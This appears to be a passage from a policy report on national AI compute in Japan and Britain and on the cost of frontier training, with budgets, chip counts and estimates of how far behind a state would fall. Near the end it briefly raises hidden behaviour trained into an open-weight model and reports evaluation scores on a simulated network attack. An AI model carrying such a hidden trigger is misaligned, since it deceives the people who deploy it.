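Japan ranks near the top of CNAS's list by disclosed spending on sovereign AI. But its government has promised far more to Rapidus, a company that hopes to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido, than to FRONTia, the national model programme run by the industry ministry, METI. The Rapidus figures below come from Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*, and the FRONTia figures from The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*.

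| Purpose | Form of support | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Training | FRONTia, fiscal 2026 to 2030 | Up to ¥1 trillion ($6 billion) |
| Chip manufacture | Shares in Rapidus | ¥250 billion, with ¥150 billion more requested |
| Chip manufacture | Research aid to Rapidus | ¥2.4 trillion, with ¥300 billion more under consideration |
| Chip manufacture | Guarantees on bank loans to Rapidus | About ¥1.6 trillion |

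The ¥1 trillion for FRONTia is a maximum. The government has fixed funding for only the first two years, starting with ¥387.3 billion, and will review the rest annually. Some of the first payment may go elsewhere, because the same budget line also covers data infrastructure, according to The Spokesman-Review. METI has requested ¥7.8 trillion for the fiscal year starting in April 2027, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026), but that total covers chips, AI and other industries together, so it reveals little about funding for training.

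Rapidus is unlikely to supply Japan with training chips before 2030. It aims to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (Digital Today's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus*). But it manufactures other companies' designs, and no Japanese company sells a training chip that rivals Nvidia's. Fujitsu plans to have Rapidus make an AI processor, but that chip is for inference, not training (Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu plans dedicated 1.4nm AI chip manufactured entirely in Japan by Rapidus*).

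### The Noetra cluster

METI has commissioned two organisations to carry out FRONTia. Noetra, the venture that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda control, will develop the models, and the national research institute AIST will do longer-term research. Noetra plans to start building its cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in April 2027 and to begin using it in June 2028. NVIDIA (2026) puts the site at 140 megawatts.

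The machine SoftBank is building in a former television screen factory in Sakai, near Osaka, is probably the same one as Noetra's. SoftBank's *Activating AI for Society* (2026) describes a 140-megawatt site there with 110 exaFLOPS of computing power, or 1.1e20 operations per second. Divided among Noetra's 27,500 chips, that is 4e15 each, the 16-bit speed of a Rubin chip. 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), a Taiwanese report, also places Noetra's chips in Sakai. Counting both projects would therefore probably double Japan's total by mistake.

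The plan for Sakai has changed a good deal. In March 2025 SoftBank meant to use the site to run AI agents developed with its American partner OpenAI, according to Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports* (2025). The site may now become Japan's main training cluster.

In 8-bit arithmetic, 27,500 Rubin chips equal about 242,000 H100s, but in 16-bit only about 110,000. They could complete a 5e26 FLOP run in a month in 8-bit, or in a little over four months in 16-bit. At SK Telecom's lower chip utilization, the 8-bit run would take about two months. No other country covered so far has as definite a plan for a domestically owned training cluster of this size on one site with one type of chip.

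The money looks sufficient, but that depends on the price of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory* estimates that the hardware would cost $1.9–2.7 billion. At Epoch AI's prices, the whole site would cost a little over $4 billion, leaving nearly $2 billion of the maximum grant for staff, electricity and data. But at the price South Korea has budgeted for its Rubin chips, Noetra's chips would cost $8 billion, more than FRONTia's entire budget.

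Noetra plans to build a reasoning model first, then one that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and by fiscal 2030 a model that understands physical space well enough to guide robots. It is not trying to catch up with OpenAI. METI (2026) reports that Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, acknowledged at the launch that Japan still has difficulty competing with the most advanced models. Even if the largest training runs grow only 2.5-fold a year, they will use about 8e27 FLOP when the cluster opens, 16 times the 2025 record.

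Its 44 investors could find it harder to agree on a single large run. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that they may withhold their factory data from competitors, or each press for a model that suits its own products. That is a serious risk for the robot project, though a plain language model would depend less on factory data. Someone would still have to persuade the investors to give up their cluster for it.

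### Chips and models Japan already has

SoftBank currently has the largest fleet. In July 2025 it had more than 10,000 chips with a combined 13.7 exaFLOPS (SoftBank, 2025), or about 14,000 H100-equivalents. In December it switched on another 1,224 Blackwell chips in a system designed to grow to more than 4,000 (SoftBank, 2025). That expansion would bring the fleet to about 25,000 H100-equivalents.

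Sakura Internet is much smaller, with sales of ¥35.3 billion and a small operating loss in the year to March 2026 (Bridge Report's *(3778)Sakura internet the Fiscal Year ended March 2026* (2026)), but it is the only Japanese company among the five suppliers of the government's cloud. The Edge Singapore reports that Sakura plans to spend ¥113 billion on AI hardware by fiscal 2030 and has spent about half, with the state covering up to ¥57.5 billion. At the price South Korea paid in 2025, ¥113 billion would buy about 18,000 H100-equivalents.

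Japan's public research centres have roughly 12,000 more AI chips. AIST's ABCI 3.0 contains 6,128 H200s, and most of the rest are Blackwells at the research institute RIKEN. The economy ministry, METI, also pays for computing time for private developers. In June 2026 it chose 16 more model projects to support (METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026)). This support gives many teams some experience, but it doesn't give any of them a training run near the frontier.

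The largest Japanese model trained from scratch with published details comes from the National Institute of Informatics. It has 172 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on about 2.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 172 billion × 2.1 trillion ≈ 2.2e24 FLOP

That is about as much compute as South Korea's A.X K1 used. Grok 4 used about 230 times as much. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has built a larger model, with about 460 billion parameters, but hasn't published its training compute. If every parameter had processed the same 2.1 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 6e24 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts design would have required less.

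A model's size alone is a poor guide to what Japanese teams can do. Rakuten AI 3.0 has about 700 billion parameters, but Rakuten built it from a foreign model, according to CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*. Noetra has recruited from the teams with the most relevant experience. Its chief executive led the development of SB Intuitions' Sarashina models, and the head of Preferred Networks, which trained its PLaMo models from scratch, directs the joint research.

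### What SoftBank's American stakes are worth

SoftBank Corp., the telecoms company, runs the Japanese data centres. Its parent, SoftBank Group, owns more than a tenth of OpenAI. That stake adds almost nothing to the compute under Japan's command, because a minority shareholder can't demand OpenAI's weights or passwords, and OpenAI would have to obey a US government order no matter who owned its shares.

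The parent's American business could even be a liability. SoftBank Group has about $135 billion of debt, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank is converting a Sharp LCD factory into a battery plant*. If OpenAI's value fell sharply, the group would have less to spend in Japan. But the group is also a partner in OpenAI's Stargate programme in the United States, and what it learns there about building very large sites could help at Sakai or at Tomakomai in Hokkaido. SoftBank aims to open a 50-megawatt hall at Tomakomai in fiscal 2026 and expects the site to exceed 300 megawatts eventually (SoftBank 2025).

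### Materials and machines as leverage

Japan's best protection against an American cut-off is its chip supply industry. Its companies make about half the world's silicon wafers and nearly all the photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, that the most advanced chip factories use. Tokyo Electron, one of Noetra's investors, makes most of the machines that apply the coating. Photoresist keeps for only months, so factories can't store enough to wait out a long embargo. The state also has unusually direct control over part of the supply, because a government-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main photoresist makers, in 2024.

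A Japanese embargo would do the most immediate harm to Taiwan and South Korea, where the chip factories are. Nvidia would suffer only once those factories' output fell. The embargo would also hurt Japan's own exporters, whose customers would look for other suppliers, as South Korean chipmakers did after 2019.

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former British official, argues that a state gains leverage from controlling a bottleneck only if it can withstand American retaliation, whether in the same industry or in another field. This condition is sensible, and Japan would struggle to meet it because it relies on the United States for its defence and hosts more than 50,000 American troops. Washington can also grant favours. The essay cites a report that the US Treasury secretary, on a visit to Tokyo, told the government that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's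 Mythos.

Japan's materials, like South Korea's memory chips, are therefore more useful for bargaining before a crisis than as a weapon during one.

### Britain's three kinds of compute

Britain's AI action plan of January 2025 divides compute into three tiers, which Chatham House summarises as public, private but UK-based, and international. The public tier covers machines that the state owns or whose time it allocates. The private tier covers any commercial data centre in the country, and the international tier covers capacity abroad that Britain accesses through partners.

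This is a useful way to plan a research budget, since a scientist may not care who owns a machine. It is less useful in a crisis, because the private middle tier groups British companies' data centres with those of American cloud companies. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can make US companies hand over data stored abroad, and Washington could also order those companies to stop serving a customer. Only the public tier and the British-run part of the private tier would count towards a national training run. Chatham House thinks fully homegrown AI is unrealistic for Britain in any case.

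The public tier is still small. Its main component is the AI Research Resource, a set of university machines that researchers and startups can apply to use. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. In 100 days it could perform 1.9e25 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, so a 5e26 FLOP training run would take more than seven years, or nearly four with 8-bit arithmetic. Dawn in Cambridge has about a thousand Intel chips. In January 2026 the government announced a £36 million successor to Dawn with AMD chips, meant to be about six times as powerful.

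The UK government wants to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". Isambard-AI's official 21 exaFLOPS assumes 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity, a technique that doubles the nominal speed by skipping some operations but rarely helps in training. On the same basis, 420 exaFLOPS would be about 106,000 H100-equivalents. If the government counted a future machine's faster 4-bit arithmetic instead, it could reach the target with far fewer.

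A hundred thousand H100-equivalents in one cluster could complete a 5e26 FLOP training run in about ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic. Britain seems more likely to spread them over several universities, which suits researchers but not a single run of that size.

### Growth zones and American pledges

Britain relies on private investors for larger data centres. It has named AI growth zones at Culham in Oxfordshire and in north-east England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. The government helps developers in these zones get planning permission and grid connections. The zones provide land and power, but the state isn't buying the chips, and a developer can lease all of a zone's capacity to foreign tenants.

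American companies made most of the big pledges in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. Nvidia said its partners would install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips in Britain, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Two of the pledged projects have had very different outcomes.

- **Stargate UK.** OpenAI planned to use up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, through the London company Nscale. In April 2026 it put the project on hold and blamed energy costs and regulation.
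- **Loughton, Essex.** Nscale plans to install about 23,000 GB300 chips for Microsoft from early 2027, equivalent to some 58,000 H100s.

Industrial electricity costs more in Britain than in almost any other rich country, so OpenAI's complaint is plausible. The price matters less to a government, because a 5e26 FLOP training run at 2030 efficiency would take only about 40 megawatts for 100 days. Even at £200 a megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost around £20 million, a small fraction of the price of the chips.

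Loughton is the more interesting site for a national training run because a British company, Nscale, will own the chips. But Microsoft has reserved them for its cloud and will presumably manage much of the software. To use them, the government would have to displace Microsoft, the customer that makes the project financially possible, and Nscale might have trouble finding another.

### Google DeepMind

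Many of the people who know how to train a frontier model work at Google DeepMind in London. At the end of 2025, the company had about 290 times as much compute as Isambard-AI has now. A training run of 3e28 FLOP needs about that much hardware in the best case.

Britain does not control the servers or models that Google DeepMind uses. DeepMind's models run on Google's servers, and most of Google's data centres are in the United States. A British order could bind the London subsidiary and its staff, but Google could close their accounts within minutes, leaving the researchers in London without servers or a copy of the model.

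Since 2022 the National Security and Investment Act has let British ministers block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI. It might have prevented the sale of DeepMind, but that took place eight years earlier, and ministers can't use the Act to reverse it.

Hiring DeepMind's researchers is more realistic than seizing control of the company. They would bring knowledge that is hard to get from papers, such as how to choose data, spot a failing run early and judge which results from small experiments will hold at large scale. Some of their skill is specific to Google, which designs its own chips and much of the software for training on them, so a new team using Nvidia or AMD machines would have to rebuild many of its tools. Google has reportedly barred some London staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they leave, so a government that started recruiting in a crisis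 would probably be too late.

Some researchers leave DeepMind to start companies in Britain. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, has founded Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised about $1 billion. A few such companies would give the British government domestic partners it lacks today, although most of their money is likely to come from abroad, as DeepMind's eventually did.

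The British government considered a national model and rejected it. Its Foundation Model Taskforce decided that "BritGPT" would waste public money. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former official who worked on the taskforce, nevertheless argues that countries like Japan and Germany may need their own models as a fallback, while access to American systems stays the priority. It compares these countries with South Korea, which built a steel industry in the 1970s against the World Bank's advice.

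The case for a fallback is good, but the steel comparison is weak. A steel mill can compete for decades, whereas a model falls behind within a year or so unless its owner keeps paying for larger training runs. The taskforce was probably right to reject a single expensive model. A permanent team with a steady supply of chips would be more useful, but Britain has not yet committed to one.

### What Tokyo and London could command

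| Test | Noetra's cluster | Britain's public machines | Nscale at Loughton | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Probably Noetra or SoftBank | The state and universities | Nscale, with foreign shareholders | Google |
| Operation | Probably SoftBank's staff | University staff | Nscale, with Microsoft's software | Google |
| Reservation | Noetra and its partners | Researchers and startups | Microsoft | Google |
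| Permission | Installed chips should keep running | Installed chips should keep running | Washington can give orders to Microsoft | Washington can give orders to Google |
| Endurance | Long enough for one run with good spares | Long enough for one run with good spares | Uncertain without Microsoft | None without Google |

As close American allies, both countries have less reason than the Gulf states to worry about getting new chips. Japan is vulnerable because one American company, Nvidia, supplies the processors, the network and much of the software for the country's main cluster. To manage without Nvidia, Noetra would need its own copies of the software and engineers who know the network.

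Japan's legal powers are also less clear than Britain's. METI certified SoftBank's computers under the Economic Security Promotion Act, which lets the ministry subsidise them and set conditions. The act was not written to let the government commandeer computers, so it would depend on the companies' cooperation. They would probably cooperate, since METI pays for much of the cluster and has worked closely with them for decades.

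By 2030 Japan could have about 300,000 H100-equivalents under national control, most of them in Noetra's cluster. The total on Japanese soil is a rough guess that adds 90,000 for the first hall at Tomakomai and 300,000 for American cloud companies, which have promised more than $20 billion but have not said how much will go to AI chips. The British total adds the planned 120,000 Blackwells to the public target, and it will be lower if OpenAI's project stays on hold.

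| Chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day run, 16-bit | 100-day run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Noetra's cluster | 242,000 | 3.8e26 FLOP | 1.7e27 FLOP |
| Japan: all under national command | 300,000 | 6e26 FLOP | 2e27 FLOP |
| Japan: all expected on its soil | 700,000 | 2e27 FLOP | 5e27 FLOP |
| Britain: Isambard-AI today | 5,400 | 1.9e25 FLOP | 3.7e25 FLOP |
| Britain: public target for 2030 | 106,000 | 3.7e26 FLOP | 7e26 FLOP |
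| Britain: all expected on its soil | 400,000 | 1.4e27 FLOP | 2.8e27 FLOP |

Japan should be able to complete a 5e26 FLOP run in late 2028 or 2029 and use its other chips for some of the experiments. Britain could do so only if it meets its target and puts most of the new chips in one place. On present plans, neither country could complete a 3e28 run, even with every foreign-owned chip on its soil. Money is not the obstacle for Japan, since the 1.6 million H100-equivalents needed in the best case would cost about ¥4.3 trillion, almost exactly what the state has committed to Rapidus if the loan guarantees count in full.

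Germany is closer than Canada to joining these two. Its public supercomputer, Jupiter, has 24,000 chips, Deutsche Telekom runs about 10,000 Blackwells in Munich, and the retail group Schwarz is building an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau with room for up to 100,000 chips. If Schwarz filled it with Blackwells, Germany would have a domestically owned site about as powerful as Noetra's, but the company has not committed to that many. Germany also plans a national open-source model, though the country's best-known developer, Aleph Alpha, now belongs to Canada's Cohere. That gives Canada the stronger company, but its plans for compute are weaker. Its C$2 billion strategy sets aside about C$700 million for a public supercomputer, enough for perhaps 30,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a 5e26 run only in the best case.

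## How far money, researchers and cheaper training methods change the picture

No country examined so far is on course to control enough compute for a 3e28 FLOP training run, the slow benchmark for 2030. A government that still wanted to train a frontier model could spend more, hire people who have trained leading models, or use methods that need less compute. All of these would help, but they would help much more with building a model two years behind the leaders than with matching them.

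### What a place at the frontier costs

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The compute used in each run has grown about fivefold a year, but cost has grown more slowly because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run cost $100 million one year would have to spend $350 million the next year and $1.2 billion the year after to keep pace.

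Most of the money goes on data centres. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is towards the low end of published estimates. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, estimates that a one-gigawatt site with Rubin chips costs up to $47 billion (Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). The higher figures partly reflect newer chips, which cost more per gigawatt but also do more computing.

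The table applies the $38 billion price to the three benchmarks, with chips as efficient as those planned for Meta's Hyperion. The best case is nine months of training in 8-bit arithmetic, and the cautious case is 100 days in 16-bit. The yearly figures use Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt, which covers running costs and spreads the building cost over the equipment's life.

| Benchmark | Best case, to build | Best case, per year | Cautious case, to build | Cautious case, per year |
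|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3e28 FLOP | $27 billion | $6 billion | $150 billion | $33 billion |
| 2e29 FLOP | $180 billion | $40 billion | $980 billion | $220 billion |

These figures cover only the machines for the final run and exclude experiments and researchers. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) broke down the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Cheap electricity, which several middle powers advertise, therefore saves a developer very little.

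Compute probably takes an even larger share now. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). It spent $1.7 billion on staff in the same quarter (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The comparison isn't exact, because the compute bill includes the cost of serving customers.

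### Paying again as chips age

In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years, but $13 billion if it lasts three. A cloud company can rent out its old chips for simpler work, but a frontier programme has to replace them sooner because a cluster just big enough for this year's largest run is too small for next year's.

Leading developers can pay for new chips with revenue from customers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and compute took 58% of it (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The company has raised $141 billion from investors and still holds $131 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so its customers have covered most of its spending so far. But even much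 larger companies are stretched. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

A state's model would earn almost nothing at first. Ministries would use it, and the government could press companies to do the same, but other customers could choose better American models or cheaper Chinese ones. The government would have to fund new chips in every budget, and skipping one generation would leave it well behind.

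### Leicht's $500 billion

In June 2026, days after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Leicht (2026) proposed in *The Moonshot* that a coalition of democracies, starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, spend about $500 billion over four years on a serious attempt. Leicht says his compute figures might be off by a lot, but he lists the items, so readers can check them.

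| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Easing political opposition, for example with electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting or taking over compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid connections and power generation | $13 billion |
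| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

The compute price looks high. Cooling and other overheads would reduce 5–6 gigawatts to 3.3–5 gigawatts for the chips, which would cost $130–190 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Leicht adds a premium because the project would be inexperienced and buying in a crowded market.

The number of chips, however, looks low. Three million Blackwells equal about 7.5 million H100s, which could perform 2.6e28 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic. That is almost enough for the final run of the slow benchmark, but the whole programme, including experiments, would need 10 to 24 million H100-equivalents for a year. If computing power keeps getting cheaper at the present rate, a buyer who spreads the same money over four years gets about twice as much, or 15 million H100-equivalents. Even in the best case, the fast benchmark would take up most of that fleet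 for nine months.

Leicht assumes that the project would need less compute than an American developer because it would have few users at first, but the saving would be limited. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than a third of its $8.9 billion of compute in the first half of 2026 to serve customers. A similar developer with no customers would still need more than two thirds as much compute.

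Leicht's estimate of staff costs is probably too high. He allows $40 billion over four years for 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million per person per year, because a state project can't offer shares that might multiply in value and would have to pay more in cash. At Anthropic's average of about $1.3 million, the total would be $15 billion. He also sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of that pay comes to only $3–5 billion.

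His $3 billion allowance for electricity is too low, but this hardly affects the total. The money would cover only about one year of full operation at American prices, and Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial prices at roughly double those.

The larger uncertainty is how much the leaders will spend. Leicht sized the project to match the planned build-out of one major American developer. Since then, Anthropic has disclosed $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026)), although much of that capacity will serve customers. In an interview with Tom Reed in June, Leicht said the price would rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would make it $600 billion by December 2026.

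Some of these errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, and $500 billion seems the right order of magnitude for keeping up with the leaders. A coalition that aimed only for the slow benchmark might manage with about $200 billion. That would buy 10 million H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's prices and pay 3,000 people at Anthropic's average rate, but it includes nothing for political costs.

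A total of $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 alone (Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026)). For the EU, Canada and Australia together, $125 billion is about half a percent of annual output. Leicht compares the $500 billion total to Germany's special debt packages. France alone would have to spend nearly 4% of its output, roughly twice its defence budget, whereas actual programmes are far smaller.

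| Programme | Money | Share of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.1 billion | 0.2% |
| South Korea's frontier programme | $3.5 billion | 0.7% |
| Mistral's current data-centre programme | $4.6 billion | 0.9% |
| Japan's FRONTia, at most | $6 billion | 1.2% |
| EU gigafactories, public and private target | $23 billion | 5% |
| All reported Emirati AI spending since 2024 | $148 billion | 30% |

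The Emirati figure is the only one of comparable size, and it includes investments abroad and sites for American tenants.

### Researchers and what they know

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, including sales and support staff (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026)). Leicht's project would have seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and the 3,000 technical staff. It would need fewer people than Anthropic because it would have less to sell. At Anthropic's average pay, 3,000 people would cost $3.8 billion a year, more than South Korea's frontier budget.

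High pay does not guarantee that people stay. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

Hiring from leading developers helps because they don't publish much of what they know, such as which data helped and which ideas failed. A team with more of this knowledge might have avoided SK Telecom's slow first set-up for A.X K1.

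Leicht describes hiring such people as a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. American developers learn from one another this way when researchers change jobs. He expects such hiring to become less effective as companies divide their secrets among smaller groups and AI agents take over more of the work. A government that starts hiring in 2029 may therefore learn less from each recruit than one that starts now.

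Hiring a leading developer's staff doesn't transfer all of its advantages. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that leading developers learn from how customers use their models and can buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning under exclusive agreements. A new developer has few customers to learn from and might have to make its own tasks.

Two American companies show that compute and money are not enough. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 620,000 H100-equivalents and Meta's AI laboratory had about a million, more than any middle power is likely to control by 2030. xAI also carried out the largest known training run of that year, yet by June 2026 it was renting its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Leicht described Meta's laboratory as troubled by internal conflict. Renting out chips can be good business and isn't proof of failure, but it suggests that xAI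 could earn more from Anthropic's use of the machines than from its own.

South Korea's Motif, with fewer than 30 people, outscored every other developer outside the United States and China. A small, skilled team can evidently reach the second rank, but nobody has yet shown that such a team can reach the first.

### Old frontier models become cheap

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold a year. The estimate is based on language models released up to 2023, so progress in reinforcement learning may be faster or slower.

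At that rate, a developer at the end of 2029 could match the ability of Grok 4, which was trained with 5e26 FLOP, using about 110 times less compute, or under 5e24 FLOP. That is about as much as the Emirati model K2-V2 took. Some 1,300 H100-equivalents could complete the final training run in 100 days, on hardware costing perhaps $25 million, so almost any middle power could afford that run.

But the leaders can use better methods too, and they apply them to much larger runs. Suppose a state completes a 5e26 FLOP run at the end of 2029 using the same methods as the leaders, whose runs take 3e28 or 2e29 FLOP. It would then have 60 or 400 times less compute. This can be converted into a delay:

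years behind = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

The state would be about 2.1 years behind the slow benchmark, in which compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, and 2.5 years behind the fast benchmark, in which compute grows 3.8-fold. Missing a year's worth of unpublished methods would add about half a year to the delay. Ten times as much compute would shorten it by only about one year, which is a poor return for a government but may be worth the money to a company competing for customers.

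### Starting from someone else's model

A state can shorten the delay by starting with an open-weight model, as the Emirati university did when it built the first K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen. It then needs compute only for the later stages. If 5% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token, training it on another 2 trillion tokens would take 1.7e24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. A machine the size of Britain's Isambard-AI could do this in about ten days.

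The result would be good but would not match the best closed models at everything. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of leading American models. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest models succeeded six or seven times.

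A country can keep running weights it has already downloaded, but it can't count on getting the next version. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and that Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark partly for safety reasons. In July 2026 there were also reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise governments to store copies of the weights and maintain the hardware to run them. A Chinese model might also contain hidden behaviour that its developer trained into it, and researchers have no reliable way to rule this out.

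A developer can also improve its model through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own on the answers. Training a model like Mistral Large 3 on ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each (50 billion tokens) would take about 1.2e22 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the compute estimated for its pretraining. Distillation works best when the questions cover the abilities the developer wants, and the student model must already be reasonably capable to learn from the answers.

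Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, requires access to the stronger model, and the companies that own such models usually forbid this use. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, research organisations and startups to prevent it. If the United States reserved the best models for its own agencies and a few trusted customers, foreign developers could neither copy the models' answers nor see what the models could do. A national model would be most useful in that kind of crisis, but distillation would then be hardest to use.

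### One run over several sites

Spreading a training run over several data centres avoids supplying all the electricity in one place, though it doesn't reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI analysed a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart and judged it feasible, but expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

The main difficulty is exchanging corrections to the model between sites. At 100 gigabits per second, this could add six months to a run. Developers could buy faster links, or they could let each site train separately for, say, 100 steps before combining the results, which would cut the delay to about two days. The copies become different between exchanges, so the final model may learn a little less from the same compute, and few teams have tried this in very large runs.

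Splitting a training run across several sites would be most useful to Europe. A 3e28 FLOP run needs about 0.7 gigawatts of IT power in the best case, which four sites of 200 megawatts could supply. France will probably find four such grid connections sooner than one of 800 megawatts. In the Gulf, where a single campus can have a gigawatt, the main benefit would be less exposure to missile strikes. Most middle powers would gain nothing because they lack the chips.

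### AI that does AI research

Leicht expects most of the workers at a frontier developer in 2027 to be AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, which the company believes it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its compute for AI research and development during one week in July 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026)).

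AI agents could help a country that is short of researchers. A tenth of a cluster with 145,000 H100-equivalents could run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3, each serving many agents at once. The agents could write code, watch for failures and analyse results, while a small group of experienced people decided what to try.

AI agents make research ideas plentiful, but testing those ideas still requires chips. If each experiment occupies 100 H100-equivalents for a week, a team with 20,000 available can run 200 experiments a week, whether its agents propose 200 or 2,000. Compute then becomes more valuable relative to people, which favours the leaders. A middle power would need to hire fewer people, but it would have more reason to buy chips.

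A state might also have worse coding agents. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and other companies might follow. He told Reed that researchers who moved to Europe without American coding agents would be "a lot slower". A state could start with agents built on open-weight models, but the leading companies would be using better ones that they hadn't released.

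### Waste or theatre

Leicht has argued both for and against national frontier models. In *Import Imperatives*, he calls them a waste of time and resources for middle powers, which he says should negotiate secure access to American models instead. He worries most about projects that fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million dollars into a national developer may wait years for results and make its companies use an inferior product in the meantime.

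*The Moonshot* reaches the opposite conclusion from different premises. It argues that a country needs its own frontier model if the best models bring a decisive advantage and allies can't rely on the United States to supply them. Leicht calls anything less "sovereignty theatre", including a developer that stays a fixed distance behind the leaders. If Washington withholds the best models, such a developer can't see the models it is supposed to follow, and if Washington doesn't, importing them is cheaper.

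Woodward and Rogoyski think that states with little existing capability shouldn't attempt frontier training, because it would take money and people away from investments that do more for security. They estimate that domestic inference for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, less than a thousandth of Leicht's budget.

Leicht presents a choice between a frontier model and imports, which leaves out partial and temporary interruptions. The June 2026 cut-off lasted nineteen days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A model two years behind the frontier would have been useful to anyone who lost access to everything. *Import Imperatives* accepts this and suggests that European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback.

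How useful a fallback is depends on the task. A model that can translate documents or check tax returns doesn't get worse at it when a better model appears. But in cyber defence, the defender's model has to keep up with the attacker's, and testing of Kimi K3 showed a wide gap between the best open-weight model and the leaders. A programme costing a few billion dollars can be worthwhile for tasks like translation, but a government that promises cyber defence on the same budget is making the kind of empty promise Leicht describes. That would cost closer to his figure of $500 billion, and he doubts that any treasury would happily pay its share.
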